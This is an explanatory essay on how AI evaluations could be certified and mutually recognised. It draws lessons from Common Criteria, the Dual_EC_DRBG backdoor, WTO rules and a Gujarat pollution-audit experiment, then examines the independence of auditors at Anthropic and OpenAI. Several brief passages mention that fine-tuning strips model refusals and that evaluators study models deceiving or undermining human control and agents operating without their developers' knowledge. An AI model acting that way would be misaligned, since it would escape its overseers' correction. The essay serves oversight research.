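The choice of model can greatly change the predicted number of deaths. Suppose that a dose of 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by 5 percentage points, and that a million people each receive 10 millisieverts. The proportional model predicts 500 extra deaths, while a model with a threshold at 100 millisieverts predicts none. Scientists disagree about the effects of low doses, so a review is legitimate, but the president announced the answer before the NRC had done one.

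The order also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows. The AEC withheld this committee's warnings in 1956, and Congress then strengthened the committee's independence.

The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026) covers in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October it finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that companies may now support their applications with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

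The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so a promoter's tests can now support an application for a commercial licence. Trump's order told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense department had already addressed. The final rule doesn't go that far. Applicants must still prove that they meet the NRC's requirements, and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC can therefore still disagree with the Department of Energy's results, but it will need enough staff and independence to do so.

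## Security certificates recognised across borders, and what trade law offers AI

The Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls, smartcards and operating systems. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, so a manufacturer can have a product tested in one country and use the result in the others. A similar arrangement for AI would let a developer pass one safety evaluation and sell in every participating country, but the record of the Common Criteria suggests that recognition tends to make the tests shallower.

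### How a product gets its certificate

The company that makes the product writes a "security target", a document stating what the product protects, against which threats, and which parts of it the evaluation will cover. The company then hires a commercial laboratory that a national authority has licensed. The laboratory sets up the product by following the company's own instructions, tests it and reports to the authority, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, writes in the study *SoK* that this process routinely takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies pay because many government buyers are not allowed to buy uncertified products.

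Many certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7. Level 1 means the laboratory tested the product's functions, and level 7 requires a mathematically verified design. The level reflects how thoroughly the product was evaluated, not how much it can withstand, so a product with few security claims can still earn a high level. According to analysts at Securosis (2008), certification up to level 4 mostly confirms that the security features match their documentation.

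Such checks do catch errors. Patel describes vendors who claim twelve encryption options for products that offer nine, and products that accept a digital credential the evaluator has deliberately broken. But the vulnerability testing in many evaluations assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Buyers who hear that a product has passed "penetration testing" probably imagine a tougher test.

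The United States once had a stricter system, in which engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) examined products themselves under a standard known as the Orange Book. Anderson and Fuloria write in *Certification and Evaluation* that an evaluation often took two or three years and required a government sponsor, and that certified products lagged well behind the market. Governments turned to commercial laboratories to get more certified products at lower cost.

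### Easy laboratories and narrow targets

A company that chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product has a reason to prefer a lenient one. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) reports that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. National authorities can revoke a bad laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no case in which one had done so.

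Recognition makes this problem worse because a company can choose a lenient laboratory abroad without losing customers. Suppose that laboratories in nine countries each catch 80% of serious flaws and those in a tenth catch 40%. If companies are spread evenly across the ten countries, the laboratories catch 76% of the flaws overall. If every company goes to the tenth country, the share caught falls to 40%, even though no laboratory has lowered its standards.

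Governments can refuse weak certificates, but this can be awkward when their own laboratories did the evaluation. In the late 1990s France was arguing with Britain and Germany over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. The French proposals would have favoured French suppliers, and Britain and Germany thought them insecure. France wrote security requirements that suited its industry and had an English laboratory carry out the evaluation. Objecting would have meant casting doubt on Britain's own laboratories, and according to Anderson and Fuloria, Britain said nothing, though this meant accepting a weaker device.

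Both researchers are critics of the system, and this is one case. But it shows how selling testing abroad can give a country a reason not to question a test. Britain's plans to export AI assurance could put it in the same position.

The company also writes the security target and can leave out whatever is hard to defend. Microsoft's Windows NT earned its certificate as a workstation without a disk, a set-up few customers used. IBM's 4758, a device that guards banks' encryption keys, earned the top level under FIPS 140, a similar American scheme. The evaluators had tested the hardware and its core software but not the banking software that ran on it. That software let an attacker combine two weak keys into one that the device treated as strong, then use it to extract the bank's other keys. Most customers did not know that the certificate excluded the banking software.

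Some sellers used the Common Criteria name without obtaining a certificate. British banks described their card terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". A laboratory had evaluated them, but no government body had reviewed its work, and the banks' trade association kept the laboratory's name and report secret. Under the requirements, tampering with one terminal should have cost a criminal at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues found that a small hole in the case and a paperclip were enough to tamper with one model. GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the scheme, disclaimed responsibility because nobody had asked it for a certificate. Similarly, a foreign buyer who reads that an American export package is "vetted" can't tell from that word who tested what.

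### What members stopped recognising in 2014

The members' arrangement of May 2000 covered certificates up to level 4. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, summarises the narrower arrangement that replaced it in September 2014. Members now recognise a new certificate if the laboratory tested the product strictly against a "collaborative protection profile", a list of requirements that members and industry have agreed for one type of product, such as network devices. Otherwise, they generally recognise the evaluation only up to level 2. A company can still pay for a level 5 evaluation, but other members don't have to accept the part above level 2.

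The reason is probably that shallow, standardised tests are easier for other countries to accept than deep ones. If a profile lists every step, laboratories in Ottawa and Seoul should get much the same result. A search for unknown flaws depends on the testers' skill, curiosity and time, which a foreign authority cannot judge from a certificate. Members mostly chose to limit recognition to work they could compare rather than trust one another's judgement.

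The United States has gone furthest in this direction by dropping the levels from its scheme and requiring every product in a category to meet the same profile exactly. That makes it hard to choose a flattering target, but it also removes any reward for deeper testing. Europe still uses the levels. A smaller group of European agencies had its own recognition agreement, and the European Union's new certification scheme builds on it, according to the text of the regulation on Lexaris. Patel doubts that the American and European approaches will necessarily stay compatible.

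### Are certified products more secure?

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, examined all 5,356 certificates on the Common Criteria website and matched the products with the main American database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability in 362 products. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product had received its certificate, which isn't damning in itself, since no test finds every flaw. But the other 41% were already public when the product was certified.

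The researchers also checked whether products with higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. The level had almost no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.02, where 0 means none and −1 a perfect inverse relationship). Its correlation with their average severity was clearer, at −0.28. The researchers call this strong, which seems an overstatement because it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. Still, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and buyers would have good reason to pay for fewer severe flaws.

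This doesn't show that certification caused the improvement. Companies that pay for a high level may be more careful anyway, or make simpler products. The study had no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification helps at all. It also left smartcards out of the comparison, because their makers rarely report flaws to that database. Smartcards are among the products that laboratories test most thoroughly, so the study may have missed the scheme's best results.

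Some of the worst failures of cross-border certification have also involved smart cards and their chips. In 2017 researchers announced ROCA, a flaw in how some Infineon chips generated encryption keys. The chips held high-level security certificates, and other companies had built them into their own certified products. The flaw affected Estonia's identity cards, which had been certified in France. EU members had received an official warning that June, but it named products with German certificates and a company that hadn't made the chip. The Estonian government didn't learn that its cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

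Certifying a component saves work for everyone who builds on it, but any flaw the evaluation misses spreads to their products. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) identified just a dozen components that at least 10% of all certified products rely on. Many AI products likewise run on a few models. If every country accepted one evaluator's verdict on such a model, there might be nobody looking for what that evaluator had missed.

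### Dual_EC_DRBG, the standard with a suspected back door

NIST, the laboratory that houses CAISI, has lost foreign users' trust before. Companies and governments far beyond the United States use its cryptography standards. In June 2006 it published four methods for generating random numbers, and the NSA had supplied two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG. The document listed two NIST employees as its authors. The NSA protects American communications, but it also intercepts foreign ones, which is easier if the encryption is weak.

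Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from numbers that nobody else can guess. Dual_EC_DRBG produces such numbers from a hidden starting number and two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step the computer multiplies the hidden number by Q to get its output and by P to get the next hidden number. Undoing either multiplication is practically impossible. But if whoever chose the points made P by multiplying Q by a secret number, *d*, that person can multiply one output by *d* to get the next hidden number, because multiplying by Q and then by *d* is the same as multiplying by P. The computer trims a little off each output, but an attacker can find the missing part by trying the possibilities. From then on the attacker can predict every number the computer generates, including its secret keys. An outsider who sees only P and Q can't tell whether anyone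 knows *d*.

The NSA chose P and Q. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. A colleague outside NIST replied that Q could have been generated in a way that ruled out a secret, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea". *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the exchange. Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in 2007, but NIST kept the method, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers.

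Certification then helped to spread the weakness. NIST let companies generate their own points, but it validated only products that included the NSA's. More than 50 validated products included the method, though many may never have used it. The United States also took the method to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where it objected to the whole of a nearly finished draft on random numbers and offered 153 pages of its own, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which ISO adopted in 2005.

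In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption. Within days NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the affair for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, thought a back door "highly likely" (*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, 2014), though none of this proves that the NSA kept *d*. NIST dropped the method from its draft guidance in 2014 and from the final version the next year (NIST, 2015).

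Felten found that NIST had acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgement. NIST had no specialist in the relevant mathematics at the time, and the NSA's past advice had been good and had strengthened two standards. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to publish a method that could have one.

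Distrust also spread to a set of elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures, although no known attack breaks them. The NSA had supplied the starting numbers for these too, and NIST checked that the curves followed from those numbers by the published procedure. Felten still advised NIST to generate new curves in public, because users could no longer be sure that the NSA hadn't searched for starting numbers that led to a weak curve. He warned that even the appearance of a back door discourages people from adopting a standard.

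*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) lists NIST's reforms, which include naming NSA co-authors, answering comments in public and hiring more cryptographers. Kelsey described the underlying problem as "NIST and NSA have different missions." He thought procedures like these mostly wouldn't be enough without a change of culture and more expertise independent of the NSA.

A foreign ministry is in roughly the position of the cryptographers after 2013. It can't inspect CAISI's private tests, and it knows that the office, whose second mission is to defend American technology abroad, has a stake in how American products fare. That mission is much less sinister than eavesdropping, and a benchmark can't hide the same kind of mathematical trapdoor. The lack of evidence that anyone has distorted a score is also reassuring, but NIST gave the same sort of answer about the secret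 numbers in 2007.

### What world trade rules require

No treaty requires a country to accept another's AI evaluations. The most relevant general rules are in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995. The agreement covers conformity assessment, meaning any procedure for determining whether a product meets a technical regulation or standard.

Under Article 5, a government must not treat foreign products worse than comparable domestic ones when it tests them. Its procedures must be no stricter than necessary to give it confidence that products comply. It should normally base them on international guides where these exist, but may depart from the guides for reasons such as national security. Under Article 6, which covers recognition, members must accept the results of other members' procedures "whenever possible", but only if they are satisfied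 that those procedures give as much assurance as their own. They may first ask for proof that the foreign testers are competent. The article also encourages members to negotiate recognition agreements but does not oblige them to conclude any.

An importing country keeps the right to judge a foreign test. Brazil could refuse a CAISI result on the ground that CAISI's methods are unpublished, and the United States would have trouble showing that Brazil had no reason to doubt it. If Brazil tested American models itself but waived the test for Brazilian ones, the United States would have a much stronger complaint.

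Three features of the agreement limit its use for AI. First, it covers only goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, which falls under separate and looser WTO rules. Downloaded weights are harder to classify. Second, the agreement excludes the specifications that governments set for their own purchases, so it doesn't limit what a ministry can require when it buys a chatbot for its staff. Third, a conformity assessment checks whether a product meets a requirement. CAISI's reports on Chinese models describe capabilities and weaknesses but don't apply a pass mark, so other countries would have no certificate to recognise.

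### European assessors and American standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does set requirements, and Article 39 lets a body in a non-EU country do the work of a European "notified body", the Act's term for an approved independent assessor, if the EU has an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the Act's conditions on competence and independence, or equivalent ones. Under such an agreement, a qualifying American laboratory could issue a certificate valid in Europe, but it would be testing against European rules.

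Even with such an agreement, Article 39 would cover only part of the market. The Act requires assessments of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work as safety components in medical devices. Developers do the assessment themselves for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment. Independent assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed independent assessment under other laws. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks, but under a separate part of the Act that the European Commission enforces. Article 39 gives a CAISI test of such a model no standing.

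The timetable has also slipped. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Assessors, foreign or European, will have little experience with these rules before those dates.

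The United States has taken a different approach in its "reciprocal trade" agreements, negotiated in 2025 and 2026 with countries facing new American tariffs. Malaysia and Cambodia signed in October 2025, and Argentina and Indonesia in February 2026. The partners promised to accept certain American approvals in place of their own. For example, they would admit cars built to US safety standards and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. Argentina also made a general promise not to require further conformity assessment for American goods that comply with US or international standards.

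The American clauses are a much bigger concession than Article 39. Under Article 39, the exporter's laboratory applies the importer's rules, while the American clauses require the importer to accept the exporter's rules as well. The obligation is mostly one-way, and the partner must accept the result whatever it thinks of the test. Canada's dispute with Washington over the Gulfstream jets was about whether Canadian engineers had finished their review, but a partner that signs one of these clauses agrees not to do a review.

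None of these clauses requires a partner to accept an evaluation of an AI model's dangerous capabilities or safeguards, but they could cover some AI indirectly. The FDA has authorised many medical devices that contain AI, so a partner that accepts its approvals accepts those too. The general promise about goods might cover a robot but probably not a chatbot subscription. If the US government later wrote a standard for AI models and asked partners to recognise it, the car and medical clauses would be an obvious template.

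A clause requiring partners to accept CAISI's certificate would give Commerce a direct commercial interest in the content of the test. At present, a lenient CAISI evaluation is useful only if foreign buyers believe it. Under such a clause, a lenient test would open partners' markets even if nobody believed it. The WTO's condition of equivalent assurance is weak, but it protects against this better than the American clauses do.

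### A fixed certificate for a changing model

If governments did agree to recognise one another's AI certificates, they would have to decide what a certificate covered. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and it doesn't extend to the next software update. According to Patel, when a company fixes a security flaw, customers therefore have to choose between installing the fix, which leaves them with an uncertified version, and keeping the certified version with the flaw.

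The scheme lets companies make small changes without a full re-evaluation, but this hasn't always worked well. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 such updates to products with known vulnerabilities. In one, the company fixed three flaws three years after certification, though all three had been public before the product was certified. In several others, the company argued that the flaw lay outside the security target and gave its reasons in a document that outsiders can't read.

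AI models change faster and in more ways. A developer can retrain a hosted model, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust its filters without the customer noticing. Anyone with the weights of an open model can fine-tune it (train it further on new material). The House committees found that fine-tuning can cheaply remove most of a model's refusals. A certificate for the original safeguards would then no longer describe the model in use.

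New tools change a model's evaluation result even when its weights stay the same. A model that can only write text may describe an attack, while the same model with a command line can carry it out. If a customer can switch ten tools on or off, there are 1,024 combinations, and no evaluator will test them all. UK AISI found that a larger token budget can turn failure into success, so the certificate would also have to specify the token budget.

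The tests also differ in what they try to establish. A Common Criteria evaluator can go through a list of encryption options and try each one. Patel points out that the behaviour of a machine-learning component is learned and can't be listed this way, and that its failures have to be discovered. Common Criteria members were reluctant to recognise this sort of open-ended search from one another, and it matters most for dangerous capabilities.

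Regulators have partial solutions. Under the AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning doesn't need one for changes that its developer planned and documented in the first assessment. The FDA similarly lets makers of medical AI get a plan for future changes approved in advance. Both approaches work best when the changes are predictable, as with a hospital's scan reader that retrains on new images every quarter. They are poorly suited to a general-purpose model that thousands of companies fine-tune and connect to their own tools.

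Certifying the developer's process instead, as the ISO/IEC 42001 standard does, avoids the problem of versions but doesn't show what any particular model can do. Governments could more usefully recognise narrow results, such as a test of named safeguards on an identified version with a stated set of tools and budget. The result would lapse when any of these changed. For an open-weight model, the buyer could confirm the version by comparing a hash of the downloaded file with the one on the certificate. Patel proposes that certified devices include a command that lets the owner check whether the device is still in the tested configuration. Hosted AI services could offer the same check, although the customer would have to trust the provider's answer.

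## Who chooses and pays the evaluator: a pollution-audit experiment and AI auditors

Critics of the Common Criteria say that letting companies choose and pay their laboratories rewards lenient ones. This is hard to prove, because a product that passes easily may simply be good. Four economists tested the same suspicion about pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories but not others, then had the pollution measured again.

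### The old system

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to choose and pay a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

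The scheme's safeguards limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the prices suggest that many auditors weren't doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, or about $200. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to use against polluters and gave most of them only a cursory look.

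### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the board and used all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
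- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing for the same clients.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

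Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. The gap between reported and true readings was worst for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors reported 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%.

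The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held up when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the same firm reported more honestly at plants that hadn't hired it than at plants that had. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused much of the false reporting, and that the reform didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

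The researchers surveyed both groups about six months after the last audits and found that pollution had also fallen. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far over the limit.

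The 29% figure may not be exact for the whole market. When the researchers picked plants in the old system for repeat readings, they gave priority to those whose auditors also worked in the reformed one. That was the right choice for comparing the same auditor's work under both systems, but it made the sample less representative.

### Which change did the work?

Plants were randomly assigned to the reform, so the researchers could be confident that the package caused the improvement. They couldn't tell how much each part contributed, because every reformed plant got the same package. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few per group to detect anything but very large effects.

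Duflo and colleagues provide some weaker evidence on two of the parts. They found signs that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but this comes from comparing years, not from random assignment. Auditors may also have learned by then that the repeat visits were real.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimated that an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would spend 26,000 rupees more to take them properly, but would earn only about 21,000 more. An auditor interested only in money would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings, unless someone was likely to check.

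The researchers also argue that each change depends on the others. If the plant still chooses the auditor, repeat readings give the auditor only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose. Random assignment also does little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive but theoretical. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit, if any, a regulator would get by adopting only one of the four changes.

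### When the measurements are true but incomplete

An evaluator can also mislead without reporting any false readings, by working hard on whatever earns credit and neglecting the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard theory of this problem. In a simple version, an employee divides limited time between two tasks, and the employer can see and reward the results of only one. A bigger reward for the visible task makes the employee work harder, but it also increases the reward the employee gives up for each hour spent on the hidden task.

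Suppose an evaluation office has 100 staff-days for a new AI model. It spends *h* days on headline comparisons with rival models and *d* days on deep testing for dangerous capabilities. The comparisons bring press coverage and thanks from the minister. Deep testing often finds nothing, and outsiders can't tell a careful search that found nothing from a careless one. If each extra day on a task adds less than the day before, the office's total reward might be

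a√h + b√d, where h + d = 100

Here *a* is the strength of the reward for comparisons, and *b* is the strength of the reward for deep testing, which may be no more than the staff's own sense of duty. The total is highest when one more day would add the same amount to either task, which happens when

h / d = (a / b)²

Suppose also that the model has a hidden dangerous capability, and that each day of deep testing has a 3% chance of finding it.

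| Reward for comparisons relative to deep testing | Days on comparisons | Days on deep testing | Chance of finding the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 78% |
| Twice as strong | 80 | 20 | 46% |
| Three times as strong | 90 | 10 | 26% |

The published scores are accurate in all three rows, and the comparisons probably improve down the table because the office spends more time on them. A reviewer who checked the scores would find nothing wrong, although the office in the last row will probably miss the danger.

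The obvious remedy, rewarding deep testing more, requires a way to measure it. In Gujarat, the repeat readings made the auditors' hidden work visible enough to reward. But the bonus covered only pollution readings, and auditors also had to advise plants on reducing pollution. The theory predicts that some would put less effort into the advice.

The other remedy is to weaken the reward for the visible task. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, this is why it can make sense to pay a fixed wage even when an employer has good measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives. A government could keep a trade secretary from announcing the scores, or give deep testing its own staff and budget so that its testers don't lose days to making another comparison chart.

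CAISI doesn't publish how its staff divide their time, so it's unknown whether its work follows this pattern. Its public reports are mostly comparisons, but it may do the deep testing in evaluations it hasn't published. Its budget is small, though, so it can't do much more of one kind of testing without doing less of the other.

### Who hires the AI auditors

AI companies are now bringing in their own outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline,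 so the companies will choose auditors before they know some of the standards they have to meet.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already made arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No standard yet |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Donors, in METR's case | OpenAI |
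| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Normally the company | Apparently left to each contract |

In every row, the company being evaluated chooses its evaluator, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. No one has announced a second evaluator to repeat a random part of the first one's work, the role the engineering colleges played in Gujarat.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, comes closest to solving the problem of payment. METR says it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. Anthropic therefore can't threaten to cut METR's fee, though METR does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. Its donors include UK AISI, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

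In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little more independent than it is, since a bank can't choose or remove its examiners. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but kept the right to remove information in narrow, agreed categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

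The first major report came out three weeks later, under broader terms that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

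A committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing material. Anthropic refused on 4 December, in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland. White (2026) accepts in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason may be genuine, and METR's main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, was hardly reassuring. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see.

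METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. An auditor concerned only with being hired again would probably have left out the second point.

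Accenture's position is much closer to that of the Gujarat auditors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose consulting work as well as the evaluation contract if a finding frightened its customers. Anthropic's own test of independence is that an evaluator should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to pass, though its evaluation team could still come to depend on one client.

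### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control.

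In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which is valuable because readers then know that something is missing. Readers of CAISI's reports get no such notice when the government withholds something.

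Goodfire's role is less like an audit, because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might sell itself to the firm it assesses has a much larger conflict of interest than any audit fee would create.

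OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's, because some dangers arise during training, long before a model is ready for release. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted a pilot with what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". This was probably sensible, since the alternative may have been no access at all, but it shows that OpenAI had more bargaining power.

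### Paying with access

No experiment like the one in Gujarat seems to exist for AI evaluators. The best recent evidence on their independence is what they say about their own compromises, and METR has been unusually frank. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. The companies could not veto the final report, but each could withdraw before approving the release of its information, without the public ever knowing it had taken part.

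METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is defensible on its own, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR made these choices even though it took no money from any of the four companies, which could still withhold access.

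Paying AI auditors from a central pool, the simplest lesson to draw from the Gujarat results, would not by itself make them independent, because they would still need developers to grant them access. A pollution auditor who loses one client can find another among hundreds of plants. An evaluator of the most advanced models has perhaps half a dozen developers to work with, and would lose a good part of its work if two of them refused access. Only a law or a binding contract can guarantee that access, even if donations or a government fund replace the developers' fees.

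Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests a different safeguard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The argument is a good one, but six weeks later METR published its assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence, because that information belonged to someone else.

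### What a second visit can't settle

Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because a chimney emits a certain amount of dust whether or not anyone measures it. The amount changes from day to day, but a second visit ten days later is still a fair check on the first. The risk of a recheck also rises quickly with the number of invented readings. If each reading has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents ten has an 89% chance that someone will recheck at least one.

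Parts of an AI evaluation are like this. A second laboratory can rerun a benchmark with the same model, tools and token budget, or send the same harmful requests and count the refusals. The scores should differ only by chance, and a larger difference would expose a skipped test or a careless grader.

Rechecks can catch an underestimate of a model's danger but can't certify that the model is safe, because evaluators see only the capabilities they manage to elicit. If a second team gets a model to take over a network and the first team couldn't, the first result was too low. If both teams fail, they may have reached the model's limit or given up too early.

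That also makes an accuracy bonus risky. In Gujarat, matching the second reading was a good sign that the first was right. If AI evaluators were paid for matching one another, they would learn to run only the same standard tests, since an unusual search could only produce a discrepancy. A bounty for proving that an earlier evaluator missed something would work better, at least for cyber capabilities, where software can confirm that an attack works. It would be harder to run for biology, where the proof might be dangerous.

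The audits in Gujarat also went to a board that could fine plants or shut them down, which is why the plants cleaned up. An honest report to a regulator without those powers might have changed nothing. Neither CAISI nor METR can stop an American company from releasing a model.

Finally, CAISI's conflict of interest comes from its ministry's wish to promote exports, not from fees. No AI company pays CAISI for a good result, so paying it from a central pool would change nothing. Randomly assigning its staff to models wouldn't help either, because they all answer to the same secretary, who wants American products to sell. That interest depends on which country a model comes from, so the evaluator's country would have to be chosen at random.

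For example, the testing institutes of several friendly governments could draw lots to decide which of them rechecks one in five of CAISI's evaluations. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, so this would have meant about eight rechecks. The draw would have to include unpublished evaluations, or CAISI could avoid scrutiny by not publishing. Other governments have their own interests, including selling testing services, but they don't all share Commerce's, and CAISI wouldn't know in advance which one would check its work.

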